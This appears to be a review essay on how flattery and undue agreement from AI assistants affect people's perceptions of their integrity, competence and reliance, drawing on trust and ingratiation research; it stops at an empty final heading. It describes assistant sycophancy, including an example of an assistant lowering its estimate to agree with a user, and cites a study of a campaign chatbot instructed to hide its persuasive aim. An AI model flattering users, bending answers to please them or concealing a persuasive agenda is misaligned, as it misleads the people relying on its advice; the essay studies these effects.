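# Integrity cues and competence cues in people's trust in AI assistants

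## What trust, perceived integrity and reliance mean

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Someone who asks an assistant for advice often can't check the answer, or could check it only by redoing the work, so people judge the adviser as well as the advice. Psychologists who study how people judge one another have long distinguished between judgements of ability and judgements of honesty, and researchers have applied these psychologists' models to AI assistants.

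Sycophancy is a large part of why that work matters. The word covers an ingratiating style, with praise and an eager, friendly tone whatever the content of the answer. It also covers undue agreement, where the content itself shifts towards the user's opinion or endorses what the user did. A person who flatters risks looking insincere. An assistant that flatters may or may not look insincere too, and people who find it insincere may still rely on it just as much.

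Suppose a woman organising a village fair plans for 100 lunches and asks an assistant for a second opinion. The assistant could reply, "Plan for about 140. You expect 420 visitors, and at an all-day fair roughly one in three buys lunch." Or it could reply, "What a wonderful event, and what a thoughtful question! You clearly have a gift for this. Plan for about 140. You expect 420 visitors, and at an all-day fair roughly one in three buys lunch. They are lucky to have you!"

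Both replies give the same figure and the same reasoning, so neither gives her better grounds for thinking that the assistant knows about fairs. The second is friendlier, but whether it makes the assistant seem more or less honest is harder to judge. The assistant has seen none of her work, so its remark about her gift has no basis. If she notices this, she may start to wonder whether the 140 is also meant to please her, although the fact that it contradicts her own figure is some evidence against that. Or she may treat the compliments as a formality, like the "Dear" at the top of a letter. Psychologists use the word "cue" for a feature like this, from which people infer a trait. Whatever she infers, she still has to order lunches, and she may well order 140 on the advice of an assistant whose compliments she does not believe.

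### Ability, benevolence and integrity

The most widely used account of what trust is based on comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to that person, whether or not the person can monitor or control that party. The paper reviews about two dozen earlier accounts of why one party seems more trustworthy than another and reduces them to three perceived properties.

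Ability is the set of skills that lets someone get results in a particular domain. A firm may trust an engineer to do an analysis, for example, but not to telephone an important client. Research on assistants usually uses the term "perceived competence" for much the same idea. Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do good to the trusting person, aside from any profit motive. The standard example is a mentor who helps a younger colleague without being required to or rewarded for it. Integrity is the belief that the other party keeps to a set of principles that the trusting person accepts. Someone who consistently pursues profit at any cost has principles of a sort, but most people would not accept them and so would not credit that person with integrity.

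Mayer and colleagues held that ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently, though in practice they often go together. In their example, a mentor who knows the company well is able to help an employee but may not do so. A mentor with both ability and integrity may still have no particular attachment to the employee, who would then be wise not to reveal past mistakes. A well-meaning but inept mentor could do real damage. A perceived lack of any one of the three can undermine trust.

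One of Mayer and colleagues' cases resembles the flattering assistant. A very able manager deals dishonestly with other people but becomes attached to one employee, and keeps finding that employee resources at everyone else's expense. The manager has been nothing but good to this employee, but the employee must wonder how long it will be before the manager betrays them too. Mayer and colleagues did not settle whether the employee would trust the manager. They thought the answer depended partly on the employee's propensity to trust, a stable readiness to trust people in general. Compliments from an assistant may similarly raise its perceived benevolence and lower its perceived integrity, because the organiser of the fair may take them as a sign both that it is on her side and that it will tell people whatever they like to hear.

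Mayer and colleagues listed evidence of integrity that comes mostly from a person's record: whether past actions were consistent, what third parties report, and whether deeds match words. They did not list tone of voice, but an older account of trustworthiness suggests how tone could matter. In their studies of persuasion at Yale in the 1950s, Hovland, Janis and Kelley treated trustworthiness as the absence of a motive to lie, so a speaker with something to gain by lying seems less trustworthy. Unrequested compliments can make people suspect that the speaker wants something. Mayer and colleagues also expected integrity to matter most at the start of a relationship, before the parties have had dealings that could show goodwill, so it may matter especially in a first session with an unfamiliar assistant.

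The model also strictly separates trust, a willingness to take a risk, from taking the risk, which happens only when the person acts. Mayer and colleagues proposed that people compare their trust in the other party with the risk they see in the situation, and act if their trust is greater. If the caterer takes back unsold lunches, the organiser needs very little trust in the assistant to order 140. If she has to pay for all of them herself, she needs much more, even though the assistant and its reply are the same. So behaviour that looks trusting may have little trust behind it. "You can cooperate with someone who you don't really trust," they wrote, for example when outside controls would punish deceit, or when nothing important is at stake.

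Conversely, someone who double-checks an assistant's answer may still think highly of the assistant. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) studies trust by AI models rather than by people, but its point about checking applies to both. A reliable partner's work can be worth checking when an error would have serious consequences, while checking an unreliable partner's work is a waste if the result could not change the decision.

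These ideas may not apply to software, because Mayer and colleagues restricted their definition of trust to an identifiable party whom the trusting person perceives as acting with volition. They noted that a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. People seem to differ on whether an AI assistant is more like a colleague or more like the weather. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked some 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete a sentence beginning "AI is like", and the answers ranged from a friend to a library. People don't judge whether a library is sincere, so a user who sees an assistant that way may treat its compliments as a quirk of the interface and never consider its integrity.

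### Warmth, and the two traits inside it

A second model, from social psychology, uses only two dimensions, warmth and competence. In *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) reasoned that people who meet a stranger or an unfamiliar group want to know what the others intend towards them (warmth) and how capable they are of carrying it out (competence). They built the model to explain stereotypes of social groups, and it was best at explaining why so many stereotypes are mixed, meaning high on one dimension and low on the other. Americans tended to see elderly people as kind but not capable, and certain successful groups as capable but cold.

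Psychologists have since extended the model to companies, animals and technology. Cheng and colleagues applied it to AI, defining warmth as the extent to which people see something as friendly, trustworthy, kind and caring. They used a language model to score each respondent's metaphor by how close its meaning was to the warm or cold end of a scale. The average warmth of the metaphors rose by 41 per cent over the survey period. Because the score combines friendliness and trustworthiness, it can't show whether Americans had come to see AI as friendlier or as more honest.

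A long-standing weakness of the warmth dimension in two-dimensional models is that it combines sociability (being friendly and likeable) with morality (being honest, sincere and trustworthy). *Moral Character in Person Perception* (Goodwin, 2015) illustrates this with two boyfriends a daughter might bring home. One is charming and charismatic but seems dishonest, and the other is aloof and quiet but seems honest. Only the first is warm in the everyday sense, yet most parents would prefer the second.

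Evidence that people distinguish integrity from competence goes back at least to *Group virtue* (Leach, Ellemers and Barreto, 2007). The researchers had people rate their own groups, then used factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds which ratings rise and fall together. Honest, sincere and trustworthy formed one cluster, which the researchers called morality. Likeable, warm and friendly formed a second, and competent, intelligent and skilled a third. Morality mattered most to how positively people saw their own group, both when the researchers asked directly and when they inferred it from the pattern of ratings.

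Goodwin, Piazza and Rozin (2014), in *Moral character information predominates in person perception and evaluation*, extended the point from groups to individuals. Participants rated how useful each of 170 traits would be for judging someone's moral character and, separately, someone's warmth. On a scale from 1 to 9, a set of traits that included honest, fair and loyal averaged 7.64 for judging morality and 5.50 for judging warmth. A set that included sociable, funny and easygoing averaged 5.15 for morality and 7.32 for warmth. Kind, helpful and a few others scored above 7 on both. Benevolence, in the sense of the management model, therefore overlaps with both morality and warmth, so a questionnaire item that calls an assistant "caring" may reflect either.

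When participants then rated people they knew, the purely moral traits explained almost eight times as much of the variation in overall impressions as the purely sociable ones. In experiments that varied the traits of imaginary people in 12 social roles, from surgeon to shop cashier, moral traits mattered more than sociable ones in three quarters of the roles and about the same in the rest. The gap was smaller in a study of 235 *New York Times* obituaries, where moral information explained about two and a half times as much as information about warmth, though warmth still made a contribution of its own. Americans also stereotype judges and librarians as more moral than sociable, and they stereotype politicians and salespeople as more sociable than moral, although salespeople are expected to be friendly as part of their job.

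Landy, Piazza and Goodwin (2016), in *When It's Bad To Be Friendly and Smart*, argued that friendliness can count against someone whose honesty is in doubt. On their account, we judge what a person intends from their morality, and how likely they are to achieve it from their competence and sociability. Skill and allies both help people carry out their intentions, so friendliness makes someone with bad intentions more dangerous. The researchers first confirmed that people judge morality, competence and sociability separately, by asking more than 900 participants to rate people they knew on 18 traits. A standard rule for deciding how many clusters to keep gave three in all ten of their analyses. Further studies showed that people value sociability and competence highly in a moral person and much less in an immoral one, but value honesty in anyone.

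Some researchers dispute parts of this account. *Navigating the Social World* (Abele, Ellemers and colleagues, 2021) brought together proponents of five competing models, including Fiske. They agreed that the dimension Fiske calls warmth has two facets, friendliness and morality. They disagreed on whether morality should be a separate dimension and whether it always outweighs the rest, and they cited work in which ability and friendliness mattered about as much as morality to a positive evaluation. This disagreement makes little difference to judging assistants, because both sides accept that friendliness and morality can vary separately, and the argument about praise depends only on that.

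The organiser might rate both replies on seven-point scales, giving the plain one 4 for friendly and 5 for honest, and the flattering one 6 for friendly and 3 for honest. If a researcher averaged the two items into a warmth score, each reply would score 4.5. Someone with only that score would report that compliments had no effect on how she saw the assistant, even though they raised her friendliness rating by two points and lowered her honesty rating by two. If the questionnaire had more friendliness items than honesty items, which can easily happen by accident, the same answers would show compliments making the assistant "warmer", and a careless reader would assume that it also seemed more trustworthy.

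Asking separate questions does not entirely solve this problem, because people's answers influence one another, which psychologists call a halo effect. In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) studied how AI models judge people and included human participants for comparison. They used descriptions of managers, borrowers and babysitters that varied in competence, benevolence and integrity. The human participants noticed the differences, but their ratings of the three traits still correlated strongly, as if they reflected one overall impression of each person. If an experiment finds that praise lowers ratings of both honesty and competence, both ratings may therefore reflect the same general dislike.

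### Stated trust, intention, persuasion and reliance

Studies of assistants also differ in which outcome they measure. Many measure only stated trust, by averaging people's answers to questions about how much they trust the assistant. Others measure intention, meaning whether people would use the assistant again or adopt similar ones. Cheng and colleagues measured both, with three questions on trust and five on willingness to adopt AI. The metaphors people chose, together with the perceptions scored from those metaphors, accounted for about 21 per cent of the variation in trust and 18 per cent in willingness to adopt. Two other outcomes are persuasion, which is a change of opinion after reading what the assistant wrote, and reliance, which is acting on its advice. Researchers have to measure reliance by what people decide or do.

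The organiser could score differently on each measure. She might tick "somewhat distrust" but say that she would happily use the assistant again because it is quick. It might also persuade her that fairs sell more lunches than she had thought, and she might still order 110 because her budget allows no more. Mayer and colleagues wrote that risk-taking "must be measured in terms of actual behavior, not willingness to engage in behavior". They added that monitoring the other party indicates less risk-taking, and that researchers should score it in reverse. With an assistant, the equivalent of monitoring is looking the answer up elsewhere.

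When the task is to estimate a quantity, researchers on advice-taking commonly measure reliance as the weight of advice. The person gives a first estimate, sees the advice and gives a final estimate. Then

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

If the organiser starts at 100, reads the advice of 140 and settles on 120, she has moved 20 of a possible 40, so the weight is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she stayed at 100, 1 if she moved to 140, 1.25 if she went past the advice to 150, and −0.25 if she moved away from it to 90. Researchers often trim values outside the range from 0 to 1 to fit within it. When the first estimate equals the advice, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero. When the two are very close, a trivial adjustment produces a huge weight or a tiny one.

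That last property causes a problem in research on sycophancy. Weights can be compared fairly between a plain reply and one that adds praise, because the advice is the same in both. But when the assistant shows agreement, the advice itself changes. Suppose the assistant lowers its figure from 140 to 110 to agree more closely with the organiser, and she accepts it. Her weight of advice is now 1, twice what it was, although she has revised her estimate by 10 lunches instead of 20. If 140 was right, she has relied more on the assistant and ended up with a less accurate estimate.

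For yes-or-no decisions, researchers can measure reliance with the switch fraction. Among the cases where a person's first answer differs from the advice, it is the share in which the person switches to the advice. If someone sorts 50 online reviews into genuine and fake, disagrees with the assistant about 20 of them, and changes 12 of those answers, the switch fraction is 12 out of 20, or 0.6. If an assistant always agreed with the user, there would be no cases to count, even if its agreement had made the user more certain of wrong answers.

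A high value on either measure is not good in itself. Over-reliance means following the assistant when it is wrong, and researchers can detect it only by including cases where they know the assistant is wrong. The usual ideal is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the assistant's reliability on the task.

### The hypothesis in four premises

The idea that an ingratiating manner costs an assistant its reputation for honesty, but none of its influence, breaks down into four premises:

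1. People read integrity from manner: the tone of a reply, and not only its content or the assistant's record, affects how honest the assistant seems.
2. Praise lowers perceived integrity.
3. Reliance follows perceived competence.
4. Praise leaves perceived competence alone.

The experiments on assistants test these premises, each of which could be false. The first is false for anyone who thinks of an assistant as a library. The second is false if people take an assistant's compliments as ordinary politeness, or if they see goodwill in the compliments and so judge the assistant more honest, as the halo effect would suggest.

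The third premise is open to doubt. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, trust depends on all three perceived properties, so serious doubts about an adviser's integrity should make people hold back, however able the adviser is. Lerman and Dover found that both integrity and competence affected people's decisions in most of their scenarios, while benevolence had less effect. But those decisions involved lending money and leaving children with a babysitter, where a dishonest person can do a great deal of harm. Asking how many lunches to order is more like consulting a reference book, so the third premise is more plausible for factual tasks with modest stakes than for advice about, say, a quarrel or an investment.

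There is direct evidence against the fourth from judgements of people. In *Unethical and Inept?*, a paper by Jennifer Stellar and Robb Willer, 1,567 participants across six studies judged people to be less competent if they had cheated on laboratory tasks, acted selfishly in economic games or received poor morality ratings from their coworkers. The participants did this even though they believed that morality and competence are unrelated. If praise makes an assistant seem dishonest, it could also make the assistant seem less able, and reliance would fall after all. However, cheating is much more serious than excessive praise, and mild doubt about an assistant's sincerity may not make it seem less competent.

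The predicted pattern could also appear if the third and fourth premises were both false. Mayer and colleagues' threshold account holds that people act whenever their trust exceeds the risk they perceive. Praise might lower every kind of trust, including trust in the assistant's competence, but still leave enough for a low-stakes task. People would then rely on the assistant as much as before in the experiment, but less when something important depended on the answer. Distinguishing this explanation from the hypothesis requires an experiment that varies both the stakes and the praise.

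Two of the claims at issue, that praise does not change perceived competence and that people keep relying on the assistant as much as before, are claims of no effect. A small study that finds no significant difference does not confirm either one. To do that, a study needs a margin of error narrow enough to rule out a meaningful drop.

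## Flattery between people, and from computers before chatbots

Psychologists were studying insincere compliments decades before AI assistants existed. Their work is directly relevant to the premise that praise lowers perceived integrity. It also suggests how flatterers might still influence people who don't quite believe them.

### Praise, agreement, favours and self-presentation

Ingratiation is behaviour meant to make others like you, and the psychologist Edward Jones wrote the founding book on it in 1964. Researchers usually sort it into four forms. *Ingratiation as a political tactic*, an article on office politics, lists them as other enhancement (praise), opinion conformity, rendering favours and self-presentation (managing the impression one gives of oneself). In a single reply, the village fair organiser's assistant might praise her gift for events, agree that 100 lunches sounds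 right, offer to draft the order form, and modestly apologise for any mistakes. The praise is ingratiating style and the opinion conformity is undue agreement. Sun and Wang (2025) drew a similar distinction in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, where they varied a chatbot's friendliness separately from its sycophancy.

Whether any of these counts as ingratiation depends on the motive. Roos Vonk, a psychologist who wrote the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, gives the example of helping a friend study for an exam, which is ordinary kindness unless the helper hopes to borrow the friend's car. Jones thought the motive was typically to get something, such as a date, a loan, a raise or a good grade. Vonk adds that people often ingratiate themselves without realising it. A kind act and an ingratiating one can look identical, so the recipient has to guess the motive, and the guess affects how honest the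 other person seems.

The more someone stands to gain from flattery, the more suspect it looks, because the motive is easier to guess. Psychologists call this the ingratiator's dilemma. An employee who needs a promotion, for example, has a lot to gain by praising the manager, and everyone in the office knows it. *Psyched-up to Suck-up* (2016), a study of how company directors win recommendations for board seats, describes the dilemma in terms of status. High-status people are the most attractive targets for ingratiation, but they tend to be the hardest to win over this way.

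Skilled flatterers can avoid the problem. JoVE, a publisher of science teaching videos, describes people who agree with a powerful person on important issues and disagree on minor ones, so that the agreement looks genuine. Effective praise is neither vague nor excessive, and it concerns something the target wants approval for but isn't fully confident about. The compliments in the fair example meet neither condition.

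### Recipients and onlookers

Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, pooled the earlier experiments in a meta-analysis. Ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people evaluated the ingratiator's performance and a significantly larger one on how much they liked the ingratiator. The effect on performance ratings suggests that praise may slightly raise perceived competence, which counts a little against the premise that praise leaves it unchanged. Neither outcome measures perceived integrity, since people can like a flatterer without believing what the flatterer says.

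*Political Skills which Increase Income*, an article on careers, reproduces some of Gordon's figures, which come from 69 studies. They are values of Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Praise had the largest effect, at 0.31, followed by opinion conformity at 0.23, self-presentation at 0.15 and favours at 0.05. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.31 means that a randomly chosen person who received praise would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who did not about 59 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. Within self-presentation, the effects ranged from 0.77 for modesty to −0.17 for self-promotion.

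Ingratiation worked less well when the target saw through it. It also worked much better in laboratories than in workplaces, where the average effect was negative. According to a discussion below the article, the setting is no longer a significant predictor in Gordon's tables once transparency is taken into account. So flattery may fail at work mainly because colleagues know one another well enough to recognise it.

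Gordon also found that the effect depended on whether the person judging the ingratiator was the target or an onlooker. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) explains why the two might differ. People enjoy hearing good things about themselves, find it hard to dislike someone who thinks well of them, and may feel that they owe the flatterer something. Because most people already have a favourable view of themselves, the compliment also sounds true, and they don't think hard about why someone offered it. Onlookers get none of these benefits, so they look for the motive. Rogers and colleagues cite a 2002 paper by Vonk as evidence that flatterers gain credibility. If so, praise could make a flatterer seem more honest to the target but less honest to onlookers.

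In studies with 4,612 participants in total, Rogers and colleagues looked at leaders who grant favours to flatterers. Observers often concluded that these leaders had naively fallen for the flattery, and rated them as less competent. If giving in to flattery looks foolish, people have a reason to deny that it affected them, perhaps even to themselves. Questionnaire answers about whether an assistant's compliments made any difference may therefore understate their effect.

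People who flatter their superiors and bully their subordinates receive the harshest judgements in this literature. Vonk (1998) reports five experiments on them in *The slime effect*. In the first two, participants judged someone who was likeable towards superiors and unpleasant towards subordinates to be extremely dislikeable and "slimy". The third found that being likeable towards superiors was enough to raise suspicion, which the unpleasantness towards subordinates then confirmed. In the fourth, the person's behaviour was unrelated to the other party's status, but participants still perceived the person as more likeable towards superiors. The fifth found that people noticed the pattern spontaneously, however much time they had to process the information.

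Being nice to the boss has a much milder effect on observers when they know nothing else about the person. Vonk (1999), in *Differential evaluations of likeable and dislikeable behaviours enacted towards superiors and subordinates*, asked 129 people to judge 20 behaviours, and they rated the likeable ones more moderately when these were directed at a superior. They discounted the friendliness but did not condemn the person. This finding is probably the better guide to AI assistants, because a user normally sees only their own conversation and can't compare it with how the assistant treats subordinates.

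The gap between recipients and onlookers also affects how to interpret experiments on assistants. Some participants chat with an assistant and receive its compliments themselves. Others only read a description of an assistant or someone else's conversation with one. These onlookers may judge the same compliments more harshly than recipients do.

### A shop with an obvious motive

People can see through a compliment and still be pleased by it. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), tested this in *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010). Their study is the closest precedent, in research on people, for the hypothesis about AI assistants. Participants read a leaflet in which a new department store complimented them on their sense of style. The store could not have known how they dressed, and it obviously wanted to sell them clothes.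 According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, participants overwhelmingly recognised the leaflet as flattery with an ulterior motive.

Chan and Sengupta started from the idea that a person can hold two attitudes to the same thing. A flattered person forms an automatic attitude at once, from the pleasure of hearing something nice, and a considered one when they think about the motive and discount the compliment. Chan and Sengupta predicted that the automatic attitude would persist alongside the considered one.

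To separate the two attitudes, they gave some participants only five seconds to answer each question and the others unlimited time. According to HKUST's summary of the paper (2010), the hurried participants rated both the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more favourably. Sincerity is part of perceived integrity, so this result fits the idea that people mark a flatterer down for dishonesty if they have time to think, but it doesn't prove it. People in a hurry might rate any leaflet more favourably, and the comparison doesn't show how sincere the store would have seemed without the compliments.

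In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Of those who chose immediately, 54 per cent took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80 per cent of those who came back three days later to choose. Chan and Sengupta's explanation is that the considered attitude was harder to recall by then, so participants relied on the automatic one. Those who chose immediately split almost evenly between the stores, even though their doubts were fresh in mind.

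The size of the gap is uncertain. HKUST's *The Business of Emotion*, an article about Sengupta's research, says that one of the studies used 55 students. If the coupon experiment was about that size, the 26-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 24 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from 2 to 50 points. The store was fictional, and the outcomes were people's choice of coupon and their stated intentions, although the same article says that flattered people were more likely to "actually purchase" from the store. Automatic attitudes predicted people's intentions to buy from the store and join its club better than considered attitudes did.

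In a further experiment, participants received bad news about the store, such as high prices and a narrow range of clothes. Their considered attitudes got worse, but their automatic ones did not. The experiment also tested why flattery works. Participants who wrote about one of their own good qualities before seeing the leaflet formed a less favourable automatic attitude, while those who wrote about something they would like to change in themselves formed a more favourable one. The compliments seem to have worked by meeting people's wish to feel good about themselves, and they worked best on those who had just been reminded of a fault. Someone asking for help with a difficult task may be in much the same state of mind.

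As the hypothesis predicts for assistants, people in these experiments doubted the flatterer's sincerity but still chose it. But the hypothesis says that people keep relying on a flattering assistant because they still think it competent, whereas in the leaflet experiments the flattery itself attracted people and the store's competence played no part. If flattery from assistants works the same way, it should increase people's use of them rather than leave it unchanged. Choosing a coupon is also more like deciding to use an assistant again than like accepting its answer.

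There is also some reason to doubt that automatic attitudes usually predict behaviour better than considered ones. Karpinski and Hilton (2001), in *Attitudes and the Implicit Association Test*, measured automatic attitudes by how quickly people sorted words into categories. Only participants' considered attitudes predicted what they did. The leaflet experiments used a different measure, a rating made in five seconds, so both findings can be right, but it would be unwise to generalise from those experiments to behaviour in general.

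Chan and Sengupta later ran four experiments on how onlookers react to flattery. Participants watched a salesperson compliment another customer on her dress sense. Their gut reactions were negative, apparently out of envy, even when the compliments sounded genuine (HKUST, 2016). People usually talk to AI assistants alone, so envy should rarely affect how they react to an assistant's flattery.

### Persuasion knowledge

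Whether people think about a flatterer's motive at all depends on their persuasion knowledge. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright used this term in a 1994 paper on consumers for what people know about attempts to influence them, such as which tactics exist, why someone would use them and how to respond. People acquire this knowledge over a lifetime of dealing with advertisements, salespeople and one another. Recognising a remark as a tactic changes its meaning. A shopper who recognises "That jacket suits you" as a sales tactic takes it as evidence about the salesperson rather than the jacket.

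People don't always use this knowledge. In experiments published in 2000, Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani found that people use it more when a motive comes easily to mind and when they have attention to spare. When a salesperson's motive was obvious, customers and onlookers both took it into account. When it was less obvious, customers who were busy with the conversation were less likely to think of it, and they judged the salesperson to be more sincere than onlookers did. Having less attention left to think about motives is therefore a second reason, besides vanity, that recipients are easier on flatterers than onlookers are.

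Shoppers seem to be wary of flattery. Main's doctoral thesis, *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, found that customers who were complimented before a purchase took the ulterior motive into account and reacted negatively. *Deliberative and Automatic Bases of Suspicion* (2007) reports four experiments in which shoppers reacted to flattery more negatively than the situation warranted, which psychologists call the sinister attribution error. The experiments also point to two kinds of thinking behind judgements of trust, one deliberate and one automatic. In the leaflet experiments the quick reaction was favourable, but suspicion can evidently be quick too, at least where people expect a sales pitch.

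The organiser of the fair is thinking about lunches, and the assistant has nothing obvious to sell her, so by Campbell and Kirmani's account she is unlikely to wonder why it is complimenting her. If the reply ended with an offer of a paid upgrade, she might see the same compliments quite differently.

### Groundless praise from a computer

Researchers studied flattery by computers long before chatbots like ChatGPT. Clifford Nass, who studied communication at Stanford, would take a finding about how people treat other people, replace the other people with a computer, and test whether the finding still held. *Slouching Toward Creepiness* (2010), The Noisy Channel's review of one of his books, quotes this recipe for experiments.

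Fogg and Nass (1997) tested the effects of flattery from a computer in *Silicon sycophants*. They had 41 people work with a computer on a cooperative task and gave each person one of three kinds of feedback: praise they believed reflected the quality of their work, praise they knew had nothing to do with it, or neutral feedback. People who got the groundless praise were in a better mood than those who got neutral feedback, thought they had performed better, and had a higher opinion of the interaction and the computer. People who got praise they believed was sincere responded in much the same way.

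The effect on people's opinion of their own performance is the oddest of these results, since they knew the praise carried no information about it. But with only about 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of three-quarters of a standard deviation between sincere and groundless praise, so it is weak evidence that the two have the same effect. The experiment shows that people can enjoy praise from a machine even when they know it is empty, but it doesn't show that they would then take the machine's advice.

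A companion study, *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), did measure behaviour, though it concerned favours rather than praise. People gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer, and they worked longer and did better work for it. There were also signs of retaliation. Flattery works between people partly because they feel indebted, and this study suggests that people can feel something like that towards a machine.

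### How AI assistants differ from human flatterers

The most important difference between an assistant and a human flatterer is motive. An assistant isn't after a promotion or a commission, so the ingratiator's dilemma may hardly apply to it. If people can't think of anything it stands to gain, they have less reason to doubt its sincerity, and its praise may reduce their trust less than a salesperson's would.

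Whether people see a motive behind a computer's flattery depends on whose motive they have in mind. Fogg (1998), in *Persuasive Computers*, argued that computers inherit intentions from the people who make, distribute or choose to use them. A user who thinks about the company behind an assistant can easily find a motive, because the company wants customers to come back. The motive is even clearer when an assistant speaks for a brand. *When Flattery Backfires*, a study of AI agents that flatter customers on a brand's behalf, found that perceived warmth and perceived inauthenticity both helped explain how the flattery affected people's opinion of the brand and intention to buy.

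Another difference is that an assistant may compliment everyone who uses it, while between people a compliment means more when the speaker rarely gives them. Praising everyone probably doesn't by itself make the praise ineffective, since the department store's leaflet was just as impersonal and still worked.

Length of use could matter more. The leaflet experiments lasted three days at most, while many people use an assistant every day for months. Workplaces are the nearest human equivalent, and Gordon's average for them was negative. A regular user may come to recognise the assistant's compliments as formulaic and hold them against it, or may stop noticing them. Neither the leaflet experiments nor the 1997 computer experiments lasted long enough to show whether either happens.

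Finally, an assistant's flattery comes with an answer. People choosing between two coupons had little except the leaflets to judge by, whereas the organiser can compare the assistant's reasoning with what happened last year, whatever she thinks of the compliments.

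## Hidden sponsorship, poor performance and personalisation in described chatbots

Researchers can test whether reliance follows perceived competence by making an assistant seem dishonest in some way other than flattery, leaving its competence unchanged, and seeing whether people still want its advice. Two studies come close to this. Both asked people to judge an assistant they had only read about, so the participants were onlookers, but they all had the same information about it. One study varied how personally a chatbot addressed its users. The other described a shopping assistant that had either given bad advice or concealed that companies paid to appear at the top of its list.

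### A chatbot that uses your name

Lalot and Bertram (2024), in *When the bot walks the talk*, applied the ability-benevolence-integrity model to chatbots in two pilot studies with 313 people and a main study with 1,001. Participants read sample exchanges between users and an invented chatbot called Conversea, then imagined talking to it themselves. The personalised version, for example, addressed the user by name and referred to earlier conversations, according to *Conversing with chatbots* (Kern, 2025), the University of Basel's article on the research.

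People tended to trust the chatbot more if they thought it was capable, honest or human-like, or if they were generally ready to trust smart technology. Ratings of its benevolence added little to the prediction of trust. People may still care whether an assistant is on their side, but those who consider it capable and honest usually assume that it means well too.

Compliments probably improve how benevolent an assistant seems more than they improve any other trait. If a flattering reply made an assistant seem kinder and less honest by the same amount, these results suggest people would trust it less overall.

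Personalisation made Conversea seem more able and benevolent, but it did not significantly raise perceived integrity or overall trust. If the main study split its participants evenly between the two versions, its margin of error was about an eighth of a standard deviation, so it would probably have detected any gain that was not small. The higher ability ratings may be partly a halo effect, although remembering an earlier conversation is also a real skill.

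People were still more willing to use the personalised chatbot because it seemed more human, not because they trusted it more. So a change of manner can make people more willing to use an assistant without making it seem more honest. The hypothesis about praise also requires perceived integrity to fall. It did not fall here, and there was no reason to expect it to, since using someone's name isn't insincere. Lalot has also advised that chatbots should not endorse everything their users say, but the experiment did not vary how much the chatbot agreed with users, so that advice must be based on something else.

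How much integrity matters depends on the kind of AI. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which performance predicted trust better for self-driving vehicles and general algorithms than for chatbots and social robots. It also cites a comparison of 20 AI systems, in which performance was a stronger indicator of trust than morality for Google Maps, while the reverse was true for autonomous killer drones.

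An assistant's manner alone may be weak evidence of its character. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which a chatbot responded to moral dilemmas. The chatbot's conversational style by itself did little to change how much people saw it as a moral agent. This is some evidence against the premise that people judge integrity by tone, though seeing a chatbot as a moral agent is different from thinking it honest.

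### Whose integrity people judge

Some philosophers would say that an assistant has no integrity to judge. On their view, we can rely on software as we rely on a chair, but we can't trust it in the full sense, which requires a party that can feel goodwill or honour a commitment. Everett and colleagues quote a critic who calls trust in AI "conceptual nonsense". Sweeney, in *Trusting Conversational Artificial Intelligence in Mental Healthcare Provision*, considers the same objection for therapy, where patients need to trust whoever treats them and a chatbot arguably can't bear the responsibility that comes with that trust.

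The objection seems especially apt for hidden sponsorship. The company, not the assistant, decides to sell the top places in the assistant's list, so if anyone has deceived the customer, the company has.

Everett and colleagues allow that the philosophers may be right about what trust is, but they treat the psychology as a separate question. People can perceive integrity in an assistant as long as they treat it as something that could be honest or dishonest, whether or not it really could. People do seem to treat assistants this way. In one study that Everett and colleagues cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Lalot and Bertram's participants also ascribed ability, benevolence and integrity to the AI itself, not just to the company behind it. But Conversea was fictional, so they had no experience of that company to draw on.

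When people know who is behind a chatbot, they judge that party too. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw a notice that it was an AI, and another saw the same notice plus the chatbot's instructions, which included hiding its aim of persuading them. Those who saw the instructions rated the chatbot 5 points colder on a 100-point scale, found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it. Seeing the instructions also roughly halved the chatbot's influence on their opinions, which moved 6.3 points towards its position, compared with 13.1 points in the group that saw only the notice.

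People also seem to consider it more legitimate for a company to promote itself than to quietly take money to promote others. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), users of Microsoft's Copilot associated paid placement with dishonest results but were much more neutral about the assistant favouring Microsoft's own links. "This is the Microsoft AI, right?" one said.

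Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, propose thinking of chatbots as highly skilled salespeople whose objectives the company sets. A human salesperson who misleads a customer shares the blame with the employer. If people see the AI as the culprit, the company may escape some blame even though it made the decision. Everett and colleagues warn that talk of trustworthy AI can shift responsibility away from developers in this way.

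### A phone plan with a hidden sponsor

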